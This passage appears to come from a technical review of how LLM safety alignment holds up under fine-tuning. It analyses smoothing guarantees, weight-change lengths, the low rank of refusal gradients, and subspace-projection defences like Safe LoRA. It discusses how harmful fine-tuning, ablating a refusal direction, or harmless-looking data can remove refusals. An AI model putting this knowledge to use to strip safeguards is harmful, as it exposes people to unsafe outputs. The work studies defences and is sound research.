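The average score S̄ can't change abruptly, even if S does. Moving the weights by δ moves the cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, and the overlap contributes equally to both averages. Only the rest can change S̄, and for short moves it makes up about ‖δ‖/(σ√(2π)) of the cloud. The slope of S̄ is therefore at most 1/(σ√(2π)). At σ = 0.003 this is 133, so a change of length 0.001 lowers S̄ by at most about 0.13.

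A stronger version of the theorem takes the starting score into account. Suppose the smoothed score is 0.9, and imagine the arrangement of safe and unsafe models that makes it fall fastest along δ. Cohen and colleagues show that this is a flat wall perpendicular to δ, with every model beyond it unsafe. Along δ, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For 90% of the cloud to be on the safe side, the wall has to stand 1.28σ ahead of the centre. After a move of length ‖δ‖, it is only 1.28σ − ‖δ‖ ahead. In general,

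S̄(θ + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ)) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(x), the normal distribution function, is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The smoothed score stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(S̄(θ)).

Cohen and colleagues also prove that improving this radius requires knowing more about the landscape. For any longer change, there is a landscape with the same average score in which the change succeeds. Noise experiments alone therefore cannot support a larger guarantee, however many directions they sample.

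The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, n. The noise has a length of σ√n, but only its component along δ matters, which is typically about σ. As n grows, the guaranteed change therefore becomes smaller relative to the noise. One of Cohen and colleagues' image classifiers, which used noise of σ = 0.25 per value, was certified on 49% of its test images against changes of length 0.5. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so the noise was about 97 long, nearly 200 times the certified change.

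### The guarantee for Qwen2.5-7B

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. The score is guaranteed to stay above one half only for weight changes shorter than 0.003 × 1.28 = 0.0038. The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so the length of the noise is about 262. (Chen and colleagues' figure of 251 corresponds to 7.0 billion weights.) The tolerated noise is about 68,000 times as long as the largest change the theorem covers. Both lengths are proportional to σ, so widening the basin would not change this ratio.

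The guarantee declines quickly with distance:

| Length of the change | Lowest possible smoothed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.005 | 0.35 |
| 0.010 | 0.02 |

With σ = 0.003, the guaranteed radius of 0.01 that Chen and colleagues list would require a smoothed score of 0.9996 at the start. Even the noise size of 0.03 in their appendix would extend the radius only to 0.038, about half the length of the harmful run.

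Better measurements could not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues calculated that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 noisy samples, even if every one of them gives the right answer. For σ = 0.003, that radius is 0.012. To cover a change of 0.071, the share of unsafe answers under noise would have to be below 10⁻¹²⁰, which no experiment could confirm.

The theorem covers the average over noisy copies of the model, but people download and run the exact weights. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing one noise vector and using that noisy copy, which they find scores about as well as many copies. However, someone who fine-tunes open weights can leave the noise out. Chen and colleagues also give a theorem for a single copy, but it assumes a limit on the slope of the unsmoothed score. That score has no such limit because it jumps whenever an answer changes from safe to unsafe.

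A model can be safer on average with random noise added to its weights than with its exact weights. In Peng and colleagues' jailbreak tests, slight noise restored some refusals. But noise would be unlikely to undo a harmful update of length 0.071. Although the noise is about 3,700 times as long as the update, its component along the update is typically only 0.003.

### How far training moves the weights

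The length of a training step is easy to estimate for Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of the squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, after a standard correction, this ratio is 1 or −1, so every weight with a nonzero slope moves by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and 7.6 billion weights, the step has a length of

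0.00002 × √7,600,000,000 ≈ 1.7.

A single step would therefore cover about 450 times the guaranteed radius. Ten such steps in the same direction would cover a distance of at most 17, or about 7% of the noise length, and covering the full length would take 150 steps. These are calculated distances, and real runs move less far for several reasons.

Many weights hardly move during fine-tuning. *TopoTuner* (2026) trained models on school mathematics with all weights trainable, and reports that the share of weights that changed by more than 0.000001 was 15% for Qwen3-8B-Base, 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and 31% for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The length of the overall weight change scales with the square root of this share, so the same proportions would only reduce the 1.7 estimate to between 0.7 and 1.0.

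Published lengths differ from the estimate by much more than that. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured very short runs to test whether outsiders can detect small changes to a model. The table compares two of its results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with Chen and colleagues' three fine-tuning runs on Qwen2.5-7B. The estimate is the learning rate times √n.

| Run | Learning rate | Estimate for one step | Measured length of the run |
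|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, one step | 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.000013 |
| 0.5B, 256 steps | 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.0035 |
| 7B, AdvBench | 0.000001 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 0.000003 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 7B, Alpaca | 0.00001 | 0.87 | 3.14 |

The harmful run on AdvBench seems to have had ten steps, but it moved the weights less than one full step. One pass through Alpaca takes hundreds of steps at usual batch sizes, yet at the higher learning rate the weights ended up less than four full steps from where they started. Evidently, either the steps largely cancel one another or many weights don't move at all.

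Rounding may partly explain why the first step was 1,700 times shorter than the estimate. The runs on the 0.5B model used BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so a change of 0.000001 is lost when added to any weight much larger than 0.0005. Rounding could also explain why, in the Alpaca runs, a learning rate 3.3 times as high produced an update 12.6 times as long. It probably doesn't account for all of the shortfall in the first step, so the absolute lengths for the 0.5B model should be treated with some caution.

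LoRA updates are even shorter. In the same experiments on the 0.5B model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights by 0.000014, 1/250 of the distance with full fine-tuning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains this by treating the LoRA update as the best low-rank approximation of the full update, which can't be longer than the full update itself. A simpler reason, which may matter more at the start, is that LoRA initializes one of its two thin matrices to zero, so their product grows slowly. *NormTune* (2026) likewise found much shorter updates with LoRA-type methods than with full fine-tuning, even at rank 256, and the difference was largest in the early layers. LoRA still removes refusals easily, so an update's short length is not evidence that it is safe.

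Even turning a base model into one that follows instructions needn't move the weights far. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports squared distances whose square roots are about 19 between BLOOM-560m and its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ, and 10 between Pythia-2.8b and Dolly. Neither distance is more than 8% of the length of the original weights. These distances, and the 26 for Qwen2.5-7B, are far longer than that of the harmful run but much shorter than the noise that Qwen tolerates.

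### Whether larger basins give useful guarantees

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model outside the guaranteed region, but argue that this matters only along the worst-case direction and that other directions allow much larger changes. This is reasonable for harmless data, but by their own account, training on harmful data moves the model along nearly worst-case directions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harmful fine-tuning, the case where developers need it most.

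Outside the radius, the theorem doesn't constrain the outcome, so it doesn't distinguish a harmful update of length 0.071 from the move of length 152 to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, along which the landscape resembled that of random noise. For the noise-averaged model, it does imply that a successful attack must have a length of at least 0.0038. If the harmful run removed refusals, and would also do so under noise, the shortest successful attack is between 0.0038 and 0.071. This range is fairly narrow compared with the noise length of 262, but it doesn't give the number of steps an attack needs. A single full step at a learning rate of 0.00002 would be longer than 0.071.

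The theorem also does not support Chen and colleagues' view that larger models should resist fine-tuning better. The guaranteed radius is proportional to σ, so it is nearly twice as large for the 32-billion model as for the 7-billion one. But the length of a full Adam step grows with √n, so at the same learning rate it is also about twice as large. Both models therefore leave the guaranteed region in the same number of steps, which is less than one. A lower learning rate would increase that number, but the attacker chooses the learning rate.

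More ambitiously, Chen and colleagues argue that very large models could learn new tasks without losing old abilities. Results on extremely wide networks suggest that the weight change needed to learn a new task shrinks as the network grows. If the basin also widens, the weight changes from fine-tuning should eventually fit inside the guaranteed region. Chen and colleagues accept that current models have not reached this stage.

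The argument also has a problem at any size, because answering harmful requests is itself a new task, and the same results would make the updates from harmful fine-tuning shorter too. No update inside the guaranteed region can teach a model to comply with most harmful requests, because the theorem guarantees that the smoothed safety score stays above one half there. Either some tasks remain out of reach within that region, and the argument from learning capacity fails for those tasks, or the region never grows large enough to hold them all. A wider basin could still protect refusals from harmless fine-tuning, where nothing directs the update towards the nearest edge.

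## Gradient measurements: does safety depend on a few directions?

If refusals depend on a small set of equally sensitive directions, the lengths measured in Qwen2.5-7B imply that the set contains at most about 560. Lengths alone cannot show that such a set exists, but researchers can look for one by decomposing gradients and weight changes. They have found that the gradients of refusals lie in fewer directions than those of mathematics or programming answers, partly because refusals resemble one another so much. The studies also count directions in ways that differ by a factor of more than a million.

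### How researchers count directions

Researchers find a matrix's perpendicular pieces and their singular values σ with a calculation called the singular value decomposition. The strongest k of r pieces hold

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²)

of the squared length. A matrix has low rank in the practical sense if a small k gives a share close to 1.

The top direction can account for a high share of the gradients' total squared length because all the examples have one component in common. For example, a model with three weights might have the gradients (3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1) on four training examples. Their squared lengths add up to 40, with 36 along the first weight and 2 along each of the others, so the top direction accounts for 90%. Subtracting their average, (3, 0, 0), removes the shared component and leaves a total of 4, divided equally between two directions,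 so the top share drops to 50%.

Stacking gives directions that run through the whole weight space, so ten directions cover ten of its 7 billion dimensions. The other method decomposes a single gradient or weight change separately for each weight matrix. A direction is then a pattern in that matrix's outputs, and it covers every weight change that affects this pattern, whatever the input. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ten output directions cover 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 dimensions, or 0.24% of the matrix. If all 7 billion weights were in such matrices, the top ten directions of every matrix would together cover about 17 million dimensions.

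### Cutting pieces out of the weights

Early evidence for a small safety subspace came from removing parts of aligned models. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, to find low-rank pieces of the weights related to safety. As Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *LoX*, removing these pieces broke the model's refusals without compromising its usefulness. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals with a change of rank 1. If r̂ is a direction in the activations, then

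W − r̂r̂ᵀW

is the matrix W with that direction removed from its outputs.

These experiments show that refusals need certain small parts of the weights, but fine-tuning could remove refusals without changing those parts, by changing other weights that override their effect. Finding out what fine-tuning does requires measuring gradients or weight changes.

### Refusals compared with mathematics and code

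The low rank of the safety gradient is weak evidence about safety unless the gradients for ordinary tasks have a higher rank. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed the safety gradient from the loss on refusals, computed task gradients for school mathematics (GSM8K) and database queries, and decomposed each one matrix by matrix. The ranges below cover the three models.

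| Top directions per matrix | Refusals | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85–90% | 32–48% | 32–40% |
| 20 | 92–95% | 52–65% | 50–62% |
| 100 | 96–98% | 75–80% | 70–82% |
| 1,000 | 98–100% | 85–88% | 80–90% |

The difference is large and appears in all three models. But refusals are an extreme case of a general pattern, because the ordinary gradients are concentrated too. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random numbers, the top ten directions would hold only about 1%.

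The length of the texts may explain some of the difference. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each token (a word or part of a word). Each term is a column (the error at the layer's output) multiplied by a row (the layer's input), so it has rank 1. A prompt and refusal totalling 30 tokens therefore produce a gradient of rank at most 30, whatever the text is about. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are usually longer. They also vary more than refusals do, whereas a batch of refusals adds up many similar terms.

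In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that measured the basins, directly tested the effect of repeated refusals. The paper is about over-refusal, the tendency of aligned models to reject harmless requests that look risky. They stacked 200 gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat for each of three combinations of prompt and answer. The harmful and harmless prompts shared the same pool of 200 refusals.

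| Prompts | Answers | Share of top ten directions | After subtracting the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless | Refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Harmless | Helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

If the 200 gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the top ten directions would hold 5% of the total. Replacing helpful answers with refusals, while keeping the prompts the same, raises the share from 29% to 57%. Using harmful prompts as well raises it to 78%. More than half of the total increase therefore occurs without any harmful requests.

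After the subtraction, refusals add only 8 points and harmful prompts add 27. Chen and colleagues conclude that the interaction between harmful prompts and refusals concentrates the gradients further. That may be right, but repetitive wording could also explain the concentration. Collections of harmful prompts tend to ask for instructions or tutorials in similar words, while the harmless prompts are more varied. Testing equally repetitive harmless prompts would help separate the two explanations.

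These figures also imply that a single direction, that of the average gradient, accounts for much of the concentration. Before the average is subtracted, 22% of the squared length of the harmful-prompt gradients lies outside the top ten directions, and the subtraction can't increase that amount. Afterwards, 41% of the remaining squared length lies outside the new top ten. The remainder is therefore at most 0.22/0.41 = 54% of the original, so the average gradient accounts for at least 46%. For harmless prompts with helpful answers, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 7%.

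### Two meanings of "harmful gradient"

In their over-refusal study, Chen and colleagues call the gradient of the loss on refusals to harmful prompts the "harmful gradient". A training step that follows it makes the model refuse more, so it is a safety gradient. Zhang and colleagues instead use "harm" for the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which harmful fine-tuning follows.

In the simple model with only two possible replies, let p be the probability of refusal and z its log-odds. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)∇z for the refusal and p∇z for compliance. The two gradients point in opposite directions, and the compliance gradient is p/(1 − p) times as long, which is about 55 times when the log-odds are 4. Harmful fine-tuning therefore starts with a strong gradient even where the refusal gradient has almost vanished.

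Real answers have many tokens. The opening words of a refusal and of a harmful answer compete directly, but the rest of a harmful answer trains the model on content that no refusal contains. The gradient from a harmful answer could therefore have a much higher rank than the safety gradient. Neither study reports the singular values of the gradient for harmful answers, although that gradient matters most for the speed of harmful fine-tuning.

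When the safety gradient is small, the wording of the refusals also matters. An aligned model already gives its own stock refusals a high probability, so they contribute little to the loss. A refusal in unfamiliar words contributes more, and much of its gradient may then teach the model the wording rather than the decision to refuse. Zhang and colleagues' main example is "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." Chen and colleagues trained on refusals written by GPT-4o. The tested models would not necessarily have worded their refusals in either way.

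The highest shares in the over-refusal study come from averaged gradients. Chen and colleagues averaged the refusal gradients of 200 harmful prompts that they had not used to construct the ten-dimensional refusal subspace. The subspace contained 82% of the average's squared length in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 85% in Llama-2-13B-Chat and 89% in Gemma-7B-it. But averaging removes most of what differs between examples. If a shared component makes up 46% of each gradient's squared length and the rest varies independently, that component makes up over 99% of the squared length of the average of 200. The higher figures therefore describe essentially one vector, and the 78% for separate gradients is better evidence about individual examples.

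### Finding the subspace from one refusal

Zhang and colleagues also report that a single refusal is enough to find the main safety directions. They compared the output directions from one example, U₁, with those from a batch, U_b, using

φ = ‖U₁ᵀU_b‖² / min(rank U₁, rank U_b).

The overlap φ is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger and 0 if the two are perpendicular. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional output space, the expected overlap is 10/4,096 = 0.0024. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the measured overlap was above 0.8.

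This is strong agreement if both subspaces contain only a few leading directions, as the term "principal" suggests. Without that limit, a large batch's subspace could include all the output directions and so contain any example's subspace, giving an overlap of 1. Even with the limit, two refusals could overlap because they use the same words and chat format. The overlap between a refusal and a mathematics solution would be a useful baseline.

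When Zhang and colleagues blocked the directions during fine-tuning, each of three general-purpose refusals worked about as well as an average over 64 examples. Refusals written for one category of harm protected that category well but did not always protect the others. So one example can replace many, but its content still matters somewhat. Projection experiments test the separate question of whether the blocked directions are specific to safety.

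### Do the gradients predict lost refusals?

For a small training step on some task, the change in the safety loss is approximately

ΔL_safety ≈ −η g_safety · g_task,

where the dot is the inner product. With g_safety = (2, 0), g_task = (−1, 3) and a learning rate of 0.1, the safety loss rises by 0.2. Only the −1 matters here, because the 3 is perpendicular to the safety gradient. A negative cosine between the two gradients therefore means that learning the task damages safety, at least at first.

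Zhang and colleagues tracked these cosines while fine-tuning Llama. The cosines were strongly negative for harmful answers, as the two-reply model predicts. For mathematics and code, they fluctuated around zero and were negative more often than positive. The conflict with ordinary tasks was therefore weak and irregular, and the evidence comes from only one model.

The changes in attack success rate fit this pattern. Five epochs on 100 harmful examples (ten updates at the reported batch size of 64) raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Five epochs on 7,473 mathematics problems (about 585 updates) raised it only to 7.6%. Many updates that conflict slightly with refusals evidently do far less damage than a few that point directly against them.

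The formula is less reliable for individual prompts. Chen and colleagues used it to predict how one training step on refusals would change a model's preference for refusing each of 200 harmless but risky-looking prompts, and then took the step. Across three models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37 (1 would be a perfect ordering). The step strengthened refusals instead of weakening them, but the approximation is the same, so a cosine between gradients should count only as a tendency.

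He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradient similarity to find harmless-looking examples that break a model's safety when it trains on them. Reading a dataset is therefore not enough to judge its effect on refusals. The finding supports the view that the direction of an update matters, but it doesn't require a small safety subspace, because two gradients can point in similar directions even if safety depends on millions of directions.

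### How much of the alignment update survives

Perin and colleagues looked for the safety subspace in finished weight changes. They aligned the Llama-2-7B base model with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, using between 22,500 and 65,600 examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. They then fine-tuned each aligned model on GSM8K. For every weight matrix, they took the top k output directions of the alignment update, Uₖ, and computed

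R = ‖UₖUₖᵀM‖ / ‖M‖.

M is the total change from the base model, which is only the alignment update before fine-tuning and also includes the fine-tuning update afterwards. The ratio of R after fine-tuning to R before it is meant to measure how much of the safety knowledge survives.

These are ratios of lengths, so they look higher than the shares in the gradient studies, which use squared lengths. For k = 10, R before fine-tuning was between 0.387 and 0.471, or roughly 15–22% of the squared length. Even 500 directions held only about two thirds. By this standard, the alignment update has a much higher rank than the safety gradient. This may be because HH-RLHF also trains helpfulness, and because the gradient changes direction over more than a thousand updates.

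Still, a few directions were enough to produce refusals. When Perin and colleagues added only the strongest pieces of the alignment update back to the base model, six pieces per matrix brought the attack success rate to 0% in the Llama model aligned with the most data. Three were enough in the other models, including two based on Mistral-7B-v0.3. This is the best evidence here that a small part of a weight change can carry refusals. The pieces that restored refusals held only a small part of the update, so the share of squared length is a poor guide to function. A direction that contributes little to a gradient could likewise matter for safety.

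After fine-tuning, R fell in every case, and Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace. But R would also fall if fine-tuning left these directions alone and only made the total change longer. A random update puts on average k/r of its squared length into k of r output directions. If the fine-tuning update is unrelated to alignment and x times as long as the alignment update, then

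R_after² = (R_before² + x²k/r) / (1 + x²).

The matrices of Llama-2-7B have either 4,096 or 11,008 output directions. For the model aligned with 65,600 examples, x = 1.45 gives the following values.

| k | R before | R after, measured | R after, calculated for an unrelated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.369 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.805 | 0.531 | 0.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.964 | 0.757 | 0.76 |

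One adjustable number, x, reproduces all four measurements, although the calculation is approximate because it applies the formula to averages over matrices. For the model with 22,500 examples, x = 2.25 fits to within about 0.01. The measurements therefore provide no evidence that learning mathematics reverses the top alignment directions in particular.

The same calculation suggests another reason why more alignment data gave more robust models. For k = 10, the surviving ratio rose from 0.39 with 22,500 examples to 0.56 with 65,600, while the attack success rate after fine-tuning fell from 53% to 15%. More examples mean more training steps and probably a larger alignment update, so the same mathematics training is a smaller change relative to it. The relative size of the two updates may matter more than any subspace. The correlation is also based on only four models, and the success rates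 are uncertain because the paper gives 33%, 47% and 53% in different places for the model with 22,500 examples.

### Different subspaces under one name

| Study | What the researchers decomposed | Share of squared length in the top ten directions | Same measurement for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gradient on refusals, matrix by matrix | 85–90% | 32–48% |
| Chen and colleagues (over-refusal) | 200 stacked gradients on refusals | 78% | 29% |
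| Perin and colleagues | Alignment update, matrix by matrix | About 15–22% | None |

Both gradient studies show that gradients from ordinary tasks have a higher rank than safety gradients, and the over-refusal study also shows how much of the difference comes from the answers being refusals. Perin and colleagues don't compare their update with one from an ordinary task, so we can't tell from their spectrum whether concentration is specific to safety. Wei and colleagues removed the safety-related parts of the model and found that it stayed useful. This directly tests whether safety can be separated from usefulness, but it doesn't measure the rank of any gradient.

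Gradients also differ from the weight changes they produce, because AdamW rescales each weight's gradient. Chen and colleagues removed the refusal subspace from gradients and found that, after this rescaling, 3.6–4.7% of the gradients' length was back inside the subspace. The effect was small in that experiment, so AdamW alone is unlikely to explain why the alignment update is so much less concentrated than the gradients.

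The subspaces could still overlap, even though Yang and colleagues found the harmful direction almost perpendicular to the alignment update. Two perpendicular changes to a matrix can affect the same output direction. For example, one might change only the first weight in the matrix's top row and the other only the second. Their inner product is zero, but both affect the first output, so blocking that output direction would block both changes.

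## Projection experiments: are those directions specific to safety?

The gradients of refusals lie in few directions, and projection experiments test whether other abilities depend on the same directions. A researcher splits a fine-tuning update into the part inside a supposed safety subspace and the part outside it, keeps only one part, and measures what the model has learned and how it answers harmful requests. The broadest study of this kind found that the main directions of the alignment update matter for mathematics as well as safety. Yet several defences that block changes in a small subspace during training reportedly preserve refusals with almost no loss of other abilities.

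### How a projection works, and why it needs a control

Let the columns of U be k perpendicular output directions of a weight matrix, each of length 1. The matrix P = UUᵀ picks out the part of an update Δ that lies along them, so

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it is. For an update (3, 4) and the single direction (1, 0), the inside part is (3, 0) and the outside part is (0, 4). Their squared lengths, 9 and 16, add up to 25. The subspace therefore holds 36% of the update's energy, the usual name for squared length in these studies.

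Both parts are shorter than the whole update, and shortening an update tends by itself to reduce harmfulness. The necessary control is a random subspace with the same number of directions, k. On average, it holds k/r of the update's energy, where r is the number of output directions. If the safety subspace holds the same share, projecting with either subspace leaves updates of the same length, and any difference in behaviour must come from the directions.

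Removing random directions is too weak a control for very small subspaces. Ten random directions out of 4,096 hold 0.24% of an update, so removing them would protect almost none of the safety behaviour. A stronger control would remove ten directions that matter a lot for something else, such as the strongest directions of the gradient on harmless answers.

### Top alignment directions also help mathematics

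Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, ran projections with random controls on five models: Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B. As their candidate subspace, they used the strongest output directions of each matrix's alignment update. They trained the aligned models for one epoch on either 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA or 4,000 harmful answers from the safety-labelled BeaverTails collection. They measured usefulness as the share of correct answers on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini grade replies to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

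The projection experiments had two controls of equal rank. One used k randomly chosen singular directions of the alignment update, and the other used k directions from a matrix of random numbers.

The top k alignment directions held no more of the energy of either the harmful or the useful update than the random directions did. In both cases the share grew in proportion to k. This agrees with the earlier calculation for Perin and colleagues' models, in which an update unrelated to alignment reproduced their measurements.

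The comparison of behaviour is fair because the energies match. The table shows what happened when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only half of the directions. The random half comes from the matrix of random numbers.

| Model | Mathematics, before → after full training | Top half | Random half | Harmfulness, before → after full training | Top half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
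| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The top half had the larger effect in all ten comparisons. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that moving along these directions changes the model more than moving equally far in other directions, whether the data are useful or harmful. Keeping an update inside the alignment subspace therefore does not make it safe. The part of the harmful update inside that subspace did more damage than a random part of the same length.

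The directions may not matter equally for both behaviours. In Llama-2, the top half preserved 60% of the gain in mathematics, against 50% for the random half. It preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 25% for the random half. The top half's advantage was also larger for harmfulness in the three Qwen models, but about the same for both behaviours in Llama-3.2. The comparison is imprecise because the differences in mathematics are only one to three percentage points, and GSM8K's 1,319 test problems give a sampling error of about one point.

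Llama-2 is probably the best of the five models for this test because alignment changed its safety the most. Its harmfulness score was 4.27 before alignment and 1.74 after, whereas Qwen-2.5 7B went only from 1.90 to 1.30. The Llama-2 result is consistent with a subspace that is partly specific to safety. But alignment also trains a model to answer in conversation, and BeaverTails answers are closer to conversation than worked mathematics is, so their advantage may have nothing to do with harm.

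Six of the ten Llama-2 control scores for harmfulness match, to two decimals, those from a separate experiment with mixed data, which suggests a copying error. The advantage doesn't depend on these six. The control scores do differ between the experiments when three quarters of the directions are kept, and there harmfulness was 2.90 for the top directions and 2.57 and 2.63 for the controls. Mathematics accuracy was 0.28 for all three.

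The alignment update changes much besides safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a purer safety subspace. They trained the base versions of both Llama models only on BeaverTails answers labelled safe and used the directions of that update instead. They again found no subspace specific to safety. However, this training barely made the models safer (Llama-2 still scored 3.54 for harmfulness and Llama-3.2 scored 3.41), so its update is a poor place to look for safety directions. They also trained a version of Llama-3.2 with direct preference optimization, and it showed the same pattern as the other models.

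### Removing the directions lowers harm and usefulness together

A defence would normally face a dataset that is mostly harmless, with some harmful examples mixed in. Ponkshe and colleagues imitated this with a mixture of 20% harmful BeaverTails answers and 80% mathematics, then removed the top alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together, whereas harmfulness would have fallen faster if those directions carried the harmful part of the update. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate but hurt mathematics less, so removing the alignment directions instead made the trade-off slightly worse.

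The evidence for this is in plots. The accompanying tables report the opposite projection, which keeps only the top directions, and show no consistent pattern. In Llama-3.2 1B, keeping the top quarter of the directions gave a mathematics accuracy of 0.20, against 0.16 for a random quarter, while harmfulness was 2.90 for both. In Qwen-2.5 7B, mathematics accuracy was 0.75 for both, while harmfulness was 1.55 for the top quarter and 1.40 for the random quarter.

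General damage to the models doesn't explain the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test stayed within about one percentage point across all projections, and the models refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. Ponkshe and colleagues also projected ten layers of the smallest Qwen model one at a time, and none of these projections separated the effects on safety from those on mathematics.

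The sizes of these subspaces limit what the study can show about a small safety subspace. The smallest contains 1% of the directions, or about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, and the others contain at least a quarter. An update that keeps 1% of its energy is a tenth as long, and it had almost no effect in any model. The results with a quarter or half of the directions are much clearer, but they involve hundreds or thousands of directions per matrix, whereas the gradient studies found most of the refusal gradient in ten directions.

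### Harmful and useful updates overlap the most

Directions specific to safety might exist outside the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of the updates with one another, using the same kind of overlap measure, from 0 to 1, as in the comparison of single refusals with batches. Random subspaces of 100 and 400 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 400/4,096, or about 0.10.

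If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update and the alignment update should overlap strongly, because one removes what the other adds. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but the harmful and alignment updates never had the largest overlap in any layer of any of the five models. At the two layer depths the paper highlights, 70% and 85% of the way through each model, the largest overlap was between the harmful and useful updates. For the models trained on safe answers alone, it was between the useful and safety updates.

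Shared training conditions may explain part of this. The harmful and useful updates both started from the aligned model and used the same optimiser and learning rate, while the model's developer had produced the alignment update in a much longer and quite different training run. Shared conditions can't explain the result for the models trained on safe answers, where the useful update was closer to the safety update than the harmful update was.

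The overlap measure could also miss a very small safety subspace. Two updates that share 99 of their 100 main directions have an overlap of 0.99, but the remaining direction could still determine whether the model refuses. Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of activations, in which two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts, has the same limitation. They accept that researchers can switch refusals on and off through a single activation direction in a particular model. They reject the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and that one can edit it without affecting anything else.

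### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, built an early defence on exactly that stronger claim. After an ordinary LoRA run, they compare each layer's update with its projection onto the alignment subspace. Where the two are too dissimilar, they replace the update with the projection. With V as a layer's alignment update, the projection is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 1.18 for harmfulness on the scale from 1 to 5. With a faster variant, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, it scored 1.055. On MT-Bench, which grades general conversation from 1 to 10, the two versions scored 5.96 and 6.34 respectively. Hsu and colleagues needed to change only about 11% of the layers in Llama-2, but up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared their method with ordinary LoRA and two defences that add safety examples to the training data, but not with a random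 projection.

The formulas suggest that the method does not work by selecting safe directions. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues trained in Llama-2 are square. If V is square and has full rank, as one would expect after ordinary training of all weights, then Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The reported protection must then come from something else, perhaps numerical error in inverting a nearly singular matrix.

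The fast variant rescales what it keeps, so it isn't a projection. It multiplies the part of the update along the i-th alignment direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of V. The squares of the singular values add up to ‖V‖², so the average factor over 4,096 directions is ‖V‖/4,096. Even if a single matrix had changed by 26, the length of the entire alignment update in Qwen2.5-7B, the average factor would be only 0.006. The fast variant therefore nearly deletes the update in the layers it changes, which returns them almost to their aligned weights, so the right control would be to reset those layers completely.

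### Blocking the refusal gradient at every step

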